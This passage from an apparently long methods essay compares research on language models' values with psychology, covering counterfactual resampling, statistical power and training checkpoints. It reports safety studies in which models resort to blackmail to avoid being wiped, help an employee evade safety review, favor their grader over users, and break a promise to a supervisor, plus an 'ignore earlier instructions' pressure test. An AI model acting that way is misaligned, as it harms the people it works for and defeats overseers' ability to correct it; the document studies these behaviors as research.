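In the invented example, if the choice came down to one fragment with two options, this method would give the lowest possible number of outputs that would have been honest without the remark, 42 of the 62. Removing the remark lowers the score of the dishonest option, and if the added numbers stay the same, that can never turn an honest output into a dishonest one. If the program instead made an independent draw each time, about 50 of the 62 would have been honest.

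Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledged that two sampling methods can give the same probabilities in every possible experiment and still imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. The researchers chose the Gumbel method partly because similar models have long been used to study human choice. A language model's counterfactual output in a particular case can therefore be observed only after someone decides how chance enters, and that decision concerns the sampling program more than the model.

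The researchers used their method to check whether supposedly precise edits to a model have side effects. One edit changed the weights of GPT2-XL, a small, older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. In one sentence, the edit also changed the museum's founding date from 1308 to 1108 and its founder to a pope. Even continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences changed, because one different word early on leads to others.

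In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) used language models to generate thousands of datasets, including one set about imaginary breast cancer patients. They recorded the background variables so that they could produce both potential outcomes for each individual, one of which is always missing from studies of people. They then gave standard statistical methods only the outcomes that a real study would have, and even the best methods struggled to estimate individual effects.

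The difference in probabilities is usually more useful for studying values than the counterfactual for a single output, because a value is a lasting tendency and doesn't depend on the chance result of one draw. The single-output counterfactual matters more when someone is investigating a specific incident, such as a lie that cost a customer money.

### Branching from the middle of the reasoning

Researchers can also restart a model partway through its written reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with difficult math problems. They cut the reasoning off before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence on the final answer than calculations, which often carried out a plan the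 model had already written.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used the method to test whether a model's stated motives cause it to resort to blackmail. In a scenario from earlier safety research, the model plays an AI assistant that handles a company's email. The messages reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning can include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

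They took four open-weight models and 20 lines of reasoning from each that ended in blackmail. For each sentence, they generated 100 new continuations from the point just before it and sorted the results into six outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They then measured the sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes without it (P) and with it (Q):

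Importance = Σ P × log(P/Q)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. In the invented example, where the probabilities of accepting the praise are 0.20 and 0.62, it would be about 0.37.

This measure has a weakness, because a model often restates a removed sentence a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever the idea came back. They defined a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts needed to get rid of its idea. They also calculated a stricter version of importance, using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

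Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them. They scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 for importance on the stricter measure. Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as a proposal to email the executive about his affair, scored higher. The simpler measure had shown little difference between types of sentence, so correcting for ideas that return after removal affected the conclusion.

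This is evidence against taking a model's stated motive at face value, but it doesn't show that the threat of being wiped was irrelevant. The emails about the wipe stayed in the context in every continuation. A model could respond to them without mentioning its survival, in which case removing a sentence about survival would change nothing. Macar and colleagues called their result a null finding and noted that the written reasoning may not match what happens inside the model. To test the threat itself, a researcher would have to edit the emails.

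Sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had little effect on the outcome, and so did sentences copied from other lines of reasoning. When the researchers instead sampled repeatedly until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. A study that used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning doesn't matter.

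Second, some influences have no single decisive moment. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and picked out cases where it gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the beginning of that reasoning into a context without the hint. The more of it they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps, so a search for a single sentence where the model went wrong would have failed.

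### Using edits to test explanations

A correct explanation of a choice should predict what happens when the situation changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that tests explanations this way. The system gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for surprising behavior, proposes causes, and tests them by editing the prompt and collecting 30 more responses.

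In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. The system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which cut the errors to 1 in 30. Another case is closer to a question about values. A model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

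The researchers then tested how well such effects can be predicted. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior substantially. It scored 0.81 for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three tools that translate a model's activations into readable descriptions did not improve the score. The descriptions usually mentioned the edited detail and the behavior, but they almost never stated that one caused the other.

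Training a model on the results of earlier edits made it much better at predicting how new edits would affect its own behavior. A different model trained on the same results did equally well, so the first apparently didn't rely on special access to its own workings. Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they made specific claims that were often wrong. A model's account of why it lied is therefore a hypothesis to test, much like a person's.

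These scores apply to behavior with a fairly clear cause. The researchers left out cases where the behavior changed for no apparent reason, such as a story whose heroine's name changed from "Sarah" to "Anna" after trivial edits. They also studied only behavior that appeared in at least 30% of responses, so they have not shown that the method can explain rare lies.

### One edit changes several things at once

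Every edit to a prompt changes its wording as well as its meaning, and models are sensitive to wording, so an effect of wording can be mistaken for an effect of meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the result of the gender swap isn't enough to show gender bias.

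In the invented example, the small standard error doesn't rule this out, because it covers only sampling randomness. Suppose the researcher adds a harmless remark of the same length, about the weather, and the model accepts the praise in 55 of 100 continuations. The departure then accounts for only 7 of the 42 points, with a standard error of 7. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reanalyzed a study of how models handle medical cases. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

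Their main remedy is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The match matters because longer paraphrases changed more answers. On one question, the rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed text went from 5% to 60%. They also recommend:

- comparing the model's probabilities directly, since a shift from 95% to 85% is real even though the answer stays the same
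- estimating the direction of the effect, because random sensitivity should push answers both ways while a bias pushes them one way
- testing whether the difference from the baseline is statistically significant.

With these controls, only 5 of 120 tests in the medical reanalysis were significant, and none of the 5 involved gender. But the controls do not erase every effect. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse, changing a man's biography to a woman's consistently shifted the probabilities toward nurse. The final answer rarely changed, so counting changed answers would barely have detected the shift.

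Another remedy from research on causation is to express the same change in many ways and see if the effect persists. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar when they had an AI agent redo each edit from a short description. About 90% of the claims they checked held up. They also removed edits that changed more than one factor. The edits they counted as successful shifted the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, far more than paraphrasing did in the medical questions.

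Paraphrases are an imperfect baseline because they can alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline. A detail may therefore matter even if changing it has no more effect than a paraphrase does. Reusing the same random draws removes chance differences from the comparison, but the edit still changes the wording and the meaning together.

### When a full reset is harder

All these experiments kept the model's entire environment in its context. In the blackmail study, the company existed only as a set of emails in the prompt. But many current models work as agents that search the web, run programs and send messages. Restoring an agent's context does not restore everything the agent depends on.

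Memory is the easiest part to fix. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the researcher has to also restore those notes to their earlier state, or the second run may begin with a record of the first. Crossover trials have the same carryover problem, but here the researcher can delete the record.

External tools are harder to reset. A web page may have changed since the first run, and a sent email can't be taken back. Researchers can record each tool's responses and replay them, but this works only until the agent does something new. If removing the remark about the teammate leads an agent to look up his new address, there is no recorded response to replay. The researcher then needs a simulated tool, and the difference between the runs may come partly from the simulation. If the simulation is clumsy, the agent may also notice that it is being tested.

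Other people and agents can't be reset unless they are simulated too. Once a real manager has read one reply, testing his reaction to a second has all the problems of testing a person twice. Outside researchers who can reach a model only through an interface must also go back to assuming temporal stability, because the developer may change the model or its hidden instructions between runs.

### From the cause of one choice to a value

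Suppose the effect of the remark persists under every control, and the teammate's departure does make the model more willing to take credit. At least two values could explain this. The model may favor honesty only when a lie could be discovered, and an absent teammate is less likely to complain. Or it may care about harm to the teammate, who has less to lose once he has left.

More edits can separate these explanations. The researcher can keep the teammate at the company but make discovery impossible, then remove him but have the manager announce a check of who did the work. If the model takes credit whenever discovery is unlikely, whether or not the teammate is still there, the first explanation looks more likely. In the die-rolling experiments, Abeler and colleagues could not tell whether an individual wanted to be honest or only to look honest. With a model, a researcher can put the same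 subject through all the conditions without it remembering the earlier ones.

The researcher can also measure how strong the tendency is by raising the reward for lying until the model lies half the time. If telling the manager that the teammate has left halves the reward needed to reach that point, the researcher can compare the two details on one scale.

Replays are most convincing when they rule out a value as the explanation for a choice. Gemma's mistake about the code came from the names of two inputs, and nobody would call that a preference. The model that helped an employee avoid oversight might have seemed hostile to oversight until the system found that it had been instructed to be bold. Showing that a model holds a value takes much more evidence, because a value has to guide choices across many situations. The researcher would need to find the same pattern in stories about sports,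 families and politics, with different wording each time, and the result would still apply only to the model tested. If the pattern appears only in stories about offices, it is a habit in that setting and a poor guide to what the model would do elsewhere.

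## Sample size, statistical power and what counts as one subject

Finding the same pattern across many stories takes a lot of data, which costs much less to collect from a language model than from people. Many studies of people have been too small to give reliable results. With a model, a researcher can easily collect 10,000 answers. A sample that large almost eliminates random sampling error, but it doesn't reduce several other kinds of error, and for some questions all 10,000 answers count as a single subject.

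### How small samples mislead

Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a statistically significant result if the effect it is looking for is real. In an invented example, 30% of employees would accept undeserved praise if the teammate who earned it still worked at the company, and 40% would if he had left. The true difference is 10 percentage points. A researcher randomly assigns 50 people to each version of the story, so the standard error of the difference is:

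√(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.40 × 0.60/50) ≈ 0.095

The observed difference must be at least 1.96 times the standard error, or nearly 19 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Since the true difference is only 10 points, this happens only by luck, about 18% of the time. That percentage is the study's power, and it means the study will usually miss the effect. Significant results average about 24 points, more than twice the true difference. With 500 people in each group, power rises to about 92%, and significant results average 10.5 points.

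Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. About 45 of the 900 wrong ideas will reach significance at the 5% level by chance. With 18% power, only 18 of the right ideas will reach it, so fewer than a third of the positive findings will be true. Raising power to 92% would bring that count to 92 and the share of true findings to about two-thirds.

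Psychologists have long known about the problem of low statistical power. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* recounts that Cohen examined 70 social psychology studies more than half a century ago and found that their average power was 0.83 for large effects but only 0.18 for small ones.

### Power and replication in studies of people

An influential estimate, based on 49 meta-analyses published in 2011, put the median power of neuroscience studies at 21%. Each meta-analysis had pooled many studies of one effect. If the pooled effect is the true one, we can calculate how likely each study was to detect it. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalyzed all 730 studies in those meta-analyses and got a similar median, 23%. But power varied a lot between fields, from a median of 11% in candidate gene studies to 32% in brain imaging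 and 50% in psychology. They concluded that low power was far from universal. The pooled effects may be exaggerated, though, in which case the true power was even lower.

In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) looked at studies that link differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health. The median brain imaging study has about 25 participants, partly because scanning costs around $1,000 an hour. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples from data on about 50,000 people to see what smaller studies would have found.

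The links were very weak. Among the 3,928 children in the main analysis, the median correlation was 0.01 (ignoring sign), and the largest that replicated in a second sample was 0.16. With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval extended 0.52 in either direction, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions by chance. In samples of fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of links replicated.

These results apply to correlations across people. Marek and colleagues noted that effects are larger in studies of brain lesions, experimental interventions and changes within one person. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that even correlational studies can use fewer people if they combine signals from many brain regions.

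The most direct test of a published result is to repeat the study. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where possible and samples large enough to detect the original effects. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The average correlation fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

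*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in fields including economics, education and psychology. About half of the papers (49%) replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original effect was absent. These replications had a median power of 99.6%, but only if the effects were as large as the original papers reported. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% power takes about 120 people, while detecting one of 0.10 takes about 780. Some of the replications may therefore have been too small to detect an effect that was real but smaller than reported.

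The replication rate also depended on what the researchers counted as one case. When they counted every claim separately, it was 55% instead of 49%. Counting claims separately is correct if the claims in a paper succeed or fail independently, but if they all succeed or fail together, each paper is one observation. Researchers who study language models face the same choice, and it affects their results much more.

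### What ten thousand answers fix

Suppose a researcher gives a model the story about the departed teammate 10,000 times, each in a new conversation, and the model accepts the praise in 62% of its answers. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/10,000) ≈ 0.005, or half a percentage point. Nobody could measure one person's tendency in one situation this precisely.

Large samples also help researchers estimate how often rare behavior occurs. If the model never lies in 10,000 attempts, the researcher can be 95% confident that it lies less than about 3 times in 10,000 in that situation. That rate would still allow up to about 300 lies in a million such conversations, so a company with a popular chatbot might want an even larger sample.

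Sampling a model's answers to one prompt many times measures only that model's response to that prompt. Treating repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from different subjects is an error called pseudoreplication. A doctor who takes one patient's blood pressure 1,000 times has still studied only one patient. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes this point about language models. Fresh answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from one model, but they all share its weights and training history, so they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are.

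The right unit of analysis depends on the research question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) defines it as the smallest thing the researcher independently sampled or manipulated. This is the model when a study compares several models, but it may be the prompt when an experiment uses only one.

### Where the remaining error comes from

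Suppose a developer wants to know how often models trained with a particular recipe lie when lying pays. It trains R models from scratch, gives each one the same P prompts and collects K answers to each prompt. If these are the only sources of variation, the variance of the overall average is:

Variance of the mean = σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(sampling)/(R × P × K)

The first term reflects how much the average rate of lying varies between training runs, the second how much lying varies between prompts, and the third how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary by chance. K appears only in the third term, so collecting more answers cannot shrink the other two.

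In an invented example, models lie half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between training runs, 30 between prompts and 40 between answers to the same prompt. With one model, 100 prompts and 100 answers to each, the variance of the estimated lying rate is 16 + 9 + 0.16 = 25.16, so the standard error is 5.0 points. Treating the 10,000 answers as 10,000 subjects would give a standard error of 0.5 points, a tenth of the correct figure.

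| Models | Prompts | Answers per prompt from each model | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 500 | 5 | 10,000 | 2.4 |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same prompts makes almost no difference. Spreading the same number of answers over more prompts helps a little, and training three more models helps the most.

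The formula leaves out some variation. As the refusal experiment showed, training runs also differ in which prompts they fail on. This adds a term that shrinks with more models or more prompts, but again not with more answers to the same prompts. If the claim is about language models in general, differences between model families also matter, and repeating the training of one family doesn't reduce the uncertainty they add.

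*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, uses a related formula, the design effect. It is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between prompts. In the first row of the table, n is 100 and ρ is 900/2,500 = 0.36, so the design effect is 1 + 0.36 × 99 ≈ 37. Even as evidence about that one model, the 10,000 answers give only about as much information as 10,000/37 ≈ 270 answers to 270 different prompts.

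Different prompts can also describe the same situation, as a thousand rewordings of the office story would. For this reason, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit. Counting each answer separately would have inflated the sample for one measurement more than a hundredfold.

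### One model as a sample of its training recipe

Differences between training runs can be large, as the experiment by Chang and colleagues shows. Each of their models gave more than 64,000 answers. If each answer had counted as an independent subject, the standard error of a model's average failure rate would have been about 0.2 percentage points. But a single model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of the average across all models with the same pretraining data and safety training.

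The recipes' averages varied by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing two recipes by testing one model from each gave the wrong order in 23.4% of cases, judged against the average of all six models per recipe, while random guessing would be wrong in 50%.

With three base models per recipe, each post-trained once, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. This is 3.44 divided by √3, as expected when nearly all the error comes from differences between models. Every model answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts did not add to the error. Getting below 1 point would take about 12 models per recipe.

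Repeating only the post-training is much cheaper but would help less. If the rough shares of variance for the base model (32%) and the post-training seed (19%) apply here, even unlimited post-training runs on one base model would leave a standard error of about 2.7 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained existing models to reason in Greek. Accuracy did not improve, so they spent several weeks building new training datasets. They then trained one version three times, changing only the random seed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any difference they had been trying to explain. The models always chose their most probable output, so the gap did not come from random sampling of outputs. The usual error bar for a test of that size, 3.4 points either way, covers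 only the chance selection of questions.

They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 training runs for each version, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not afford either. When the unit of analysis is a training run, cost limits AI researchers' sample sizes, as it does for neuroscientists who use expensive scanners, and the AI samples may have to be even smaller.

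### Error bars on model evaluations

Many evaluations of language models still report a single score with no error bar. *evalci* (2026), a software library for calculating error bars, cites earlier work by Miller showing that a correct standard error can be more than three times as large as the naive one because it treats repeated answers to one question as a group.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score. If both answer the same questions, a researcher can subtract their scores question by question, so questions that are hard for both don't add noise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes this method and the correction it needs when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. The researcher still can't tell from this comparison whether another training run would have changed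 the models' ranking.

In a study that compares models, each model counts as one group. According to *GYROval*, the standard correction for grouped data becomes unreliable with fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues measured values in 106 models, more than enough by this standard. But developers often release several models built on one base model, and the evidence from refusals suggests that such models can be near duplicates. The effective number of subjects in a large survey may therefore be well below the number of models it includes.

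### Errors that large samples do not remove

Flexible analysis is one reason findings about people fail to replicate, and more data does not prevent it. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently reanalyzed the original data from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin. Most (74%) reached the original conclusion, but 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The analysts for each study had the same data, so their disagreements came from how they chose to analyze it.

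Lin warns that when data is easy to collect, researchers may be tempted to try many prompts, settings and scoring rules, then report whichever combination worked. If a researcher tests 20 independent versions of an experiment and there is no effect in any of them, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The chance is the same whether each version uses 100 answers or 100,000.

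Large samples can mislead by making trivial differences statistically significant. With 10,000 answers to each of two prompts, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points is enough. Harmless rewording often changes a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher who wants to find an effect can get a significant difference from nearly any two prompts.

Lin recommends that researchers register their main comparison in advance and disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned. Selective reporting is easier to detect in AI research than in psychology, at least when the model's weights are public, because a skeptic can write 50 new versions of the prompt and run them on the same model without recruiting anyone.

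Collecting more data makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct a bad measure. In the refusal experiment, more answers would have brought the average failure rate closer to the software's mistaken 53%, not to the audited 28%. Lin also describes a test of whether GPT-4 could tell that someone held a false belief. The model scored 97.5% when the story placed an object in a box and 0% when the object was on the box. Repeating either version 10,000 times would have given a very small standard error and a misleading picture of what the model understood. The same could happen with an honesty questionnaire that doesn't measure honesty.

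### When one subject is enough

Ten thousand answers from one model count as one subject when the conclusion is about a training recipe, a developer's methods or language models in general. When the question is about that particular model, as when a company decides whether to release a chatbot, one subject is enough and the run term drops out of the formula. In the invented example, one answer to each of 10,000 prompts would give a variance of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and a standard error of 0.5 points. Treating every answer as a separate subject would give the same standard error, which is correct for this question.

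One model can also show that something is possible. If a developer believes its safety training always prevents blackmail, a single model that went through the training and still resorts to blackmail disproves that belief. Case reports have a similar use in medicine.

Finally, one training run may be enough if the effect is much larger than the differences between runs. Before Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their models, none of 1,000 reasoning samples was in Greek. After training, the typical sample was entirely in Greek for all three seeds, even the one whose accuracy had collapsed. A researcher could have drawn the right conclusion about language from any one of those runs, but perhaps the wrong one about accuracy. With only one run, a researcher can't tell which results would hold across seeds.

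Even for a single model, the prompts have to represent the situations that the conclusion covers. A claim about one of the model's values covers many kinds of situation, including some where the model acts instead of giving advice. Nobody has a complete list of these situations to sample from, and the standard error does not account for the ones the researcher left out.

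## Saved training checkpoints compared with long-term studies of people

A test of a finished model shows what it favors but not how it came to favor it. Psychologists have the same difficulty with adults. To find out how people acquire values, they have to follow them for years and hope they asked the right questions at the start. AI developers save checkpoints as they train a model, so a researcher can go back to an early checkpoint and run a test that did not exist during training.

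### How psychologists study changing values

Researchers who study how values develop often survey the same people repeatedly. A cohort study does this with people who were born or started college at about the same time. Other researchers compare parents with their children to see which values families pass on. But children may resemble their parents because they share genes or a neighborhood, and teenagers sometimes change their parents' minds.

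In the 1930s, the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied political attitudes at Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont where most students came from conservative families and most teachers were liberal. In a mock vote before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students chose the Republican, compared with 43% of second-year students and 15% of third- and fourth-year students. The college could have changed its students, or it could have started admitting more conservative ones. Newcomb also tested the same students year after year and found that they did become less conservative. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) followed the women into old age. In 1984, about three-quarters of them preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, who won 41% of the vote nationally.

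Political attitudes are narrower than values, and the researchers could not send similar women to a conservative college for comparison. The study also took nearly fifty years. People drop out of a study that long, and those who leave often differ from those who stay. For example, a hypothetical study of honesty might start with 500 people who score 60 and 500 who score 40, for an average of 50. Ten years later, 100 of the first group and 300 of the second have left. The remaining 600 average 53.3, although nobody has changed. Researchers can use earlier scores to correct for this, but those scores can't identify someone who later became less honest and left for that reason.

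As in crossover trials, the first round of questions can affect people's later answers. Researchers can estimate this retest effect by adding new participants in each round and comparing them with people of the same age who have answered before.

No correction can supply a measurement that nobody took at the time. If someone invents a better test of honesty thirty years into a study, it is too late to give it to the participants as children.

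### Why age, period and cohort can't be separated

Even with no dropouts, researchers would struggle to separate the effects of people's age, the period in which they answer and the cohort they were born into. Any two of these determine the third:

Age = year of survey − year of birth

Suppose that in 2000, 30-year-olds score 50 on an honesty test and 50-year-olds score 55. In 2020, the original 30-year-olds are 50 and score 60, while a new group of 30-year-olds scores 55. All three of these explanations fit the four averages exactly:

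| Effect of getting 20 years older | Effect of 20 years of social change | Effect of being born 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +5 |
| +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 0 | +10 | −5 |

The first explanation is that people become more honest as they age. The third is that age makes no difference and society as a whole has become more honest. If each effect is a steady trend, more surveys would not show which explanation is right. Researchers can add any amount to the yearly effect of age, subtract the same amount from the effect of period and add it to the effect of cohort without changing any prediction. They can detect departures from a trend, such as a sudden drop in everyone's scores after a scandal, but to estimate the trends themselves they need an assumption, such as that year of birth makes no difference.

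### What checkpoints add

A model's closest equivalent to age is the amount of training it has had, and its closest equivalent to a cohort is its training run. A researcher can test an early and a late checkpoint on the same afternoon, so the test date no longer depends on the subject's age. Checkpoints do not drop out of the study, and reloading the weights removes any retest effect.

Comparing two checkpoints from a single run can't show whether a change came from the amount of training or its content, because the later checkpoint has also seen different material. A researcher can separate the two by branching the training, which means loading one checkpoint, training copies of it on different data and comparing the results. Newcomb could not do this with his Bennington students, because he could not send a copy of each one to a conservative college.

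Checkpoints also let researchers follow development inside a model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) mapped how the parts of a tiny model responded to different patterns of text as it trained. At step 900, the map hardly separated the patterns. Over the next 8,000 steps it changed rapidly, and a group of responses to blank spaces began to split off from the rest. Models trained with four different seeds developed in much the same way. Nobody has a map like this for a model's values, so studies of values mostly rely on the text each checkpoint produces.

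### When a model acquires its opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked language models' opinions through post-training. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, on four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They saved checkpoints every 100 or 500 steps and asked each one 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

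The models' expressed opinions changed early in training. When the base model Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, the probability of a neutral answer hardly rose, but the probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. These differences matched the data, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

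The next stage is often preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two popular datasets and reported "minimal to no value drift", which seems too strong given their own figures. With one of the datasets, a method called SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.18 on immigration, more than Alpaca had, and by 0.27 on climate change. Most other changes were smaller. The researchers' explanation for the limited drift is that the two answers in a pair usually differed in style rather than opinion, so the training had little opinion to reinforce.

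They tested this by training some copies of a model to prefer supporting answers and others to prefer opposing ones. A model wrote one answer of each kind for each of 9,453 prompts. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the data favored support. When the data favored opposition, the model moved only part of the way toward it. Another method, PPO, barely changed the model because it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed more change.

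A position on immigration is only one sign of a value, and a model could change its position because it has learned to avoid controversy. The study also began after pretraining, so it can't show how much of a model's outlook had already formed by then.

### Models with the same opinion and different histories

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the training data more systematically. It used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. From these it built eleven training sets, in which the share of answers matching one group's majority rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

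They also compared five post-training paths that all began with supervised fine-tuning. One stopped there, and the others added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

To measure a model's preference, Liu and colleagues counted the questions on which it gave each group's majority answer:

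Agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides equally with both. On questions that the training had covered in different wording, the models on all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. On questions the training had not covered, they leaned the same way but less strongly.

The researchers then tried to undo these preferences in eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning could bring every version back to 0.5, using a mixture in which each group supplied between 40% and 60% of the answers. After DPO on a balanced mixture, however, the models stayed close to where they had started, and those with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. For some starting points,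 training paths that included GRPO could not restore neutrality with any of the eleven mixtures.

A model's history also affected how firmly it held its final preference. Liu and colleagues put pressure on each model to give the other group's answers and recorded how often it switched. In one test, they told the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing answer. In another, they reversed part of the change that the last stage of training had made to the weights. The results below are for models that all ended up favoring Democratic answers after two stages of training:

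| Preference after the first stage | Switched when told to ignore earlier instructions | Switched when researchers partly reversed the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The last column is not very surprising, because reversing the second stage moves a model back toward whatever it favored before. In the more informative middle column, models that had once favored Republican answers resisted the hostile instruction best, and those that had started out neutral followed it most often. A survey of the finished models would have put all three groups in the same category.

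History may not explain the whole difference. The Democratic category covers every agreement score above 0.6, so some groups may have had stronger final preferences than others. The results also come from one base model and one set of political questions. But if a value is a lasting tendency, how well it holds up under pressure matters as much as the answer a model gives without pressure.

### Whether training taught a model to please its grader

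It is hard to tell whether a model is honest because it favors honesty or because honest answers earned high scores in training. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's outputs, rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, found a way to separate these two motives. They studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and did not include safety training.

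The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what different parties wanted. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. For another copy, the researchers reversed these claims. If the copies' code matched the grader's stated preference in both cases, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'. The preferences had to conflict because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties probably shared it.

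The team first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. Its main failure was on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

Across the o3 checkpoints, the average tendency to side with the grader rose in 14 coding tests. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents, because that should have affected the results for every pair of parties. But of the four main tests, two showed a clear increase and two gave mixed results.

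To test honesty, the researchers then had a model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and gave it a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other claimed the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
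|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
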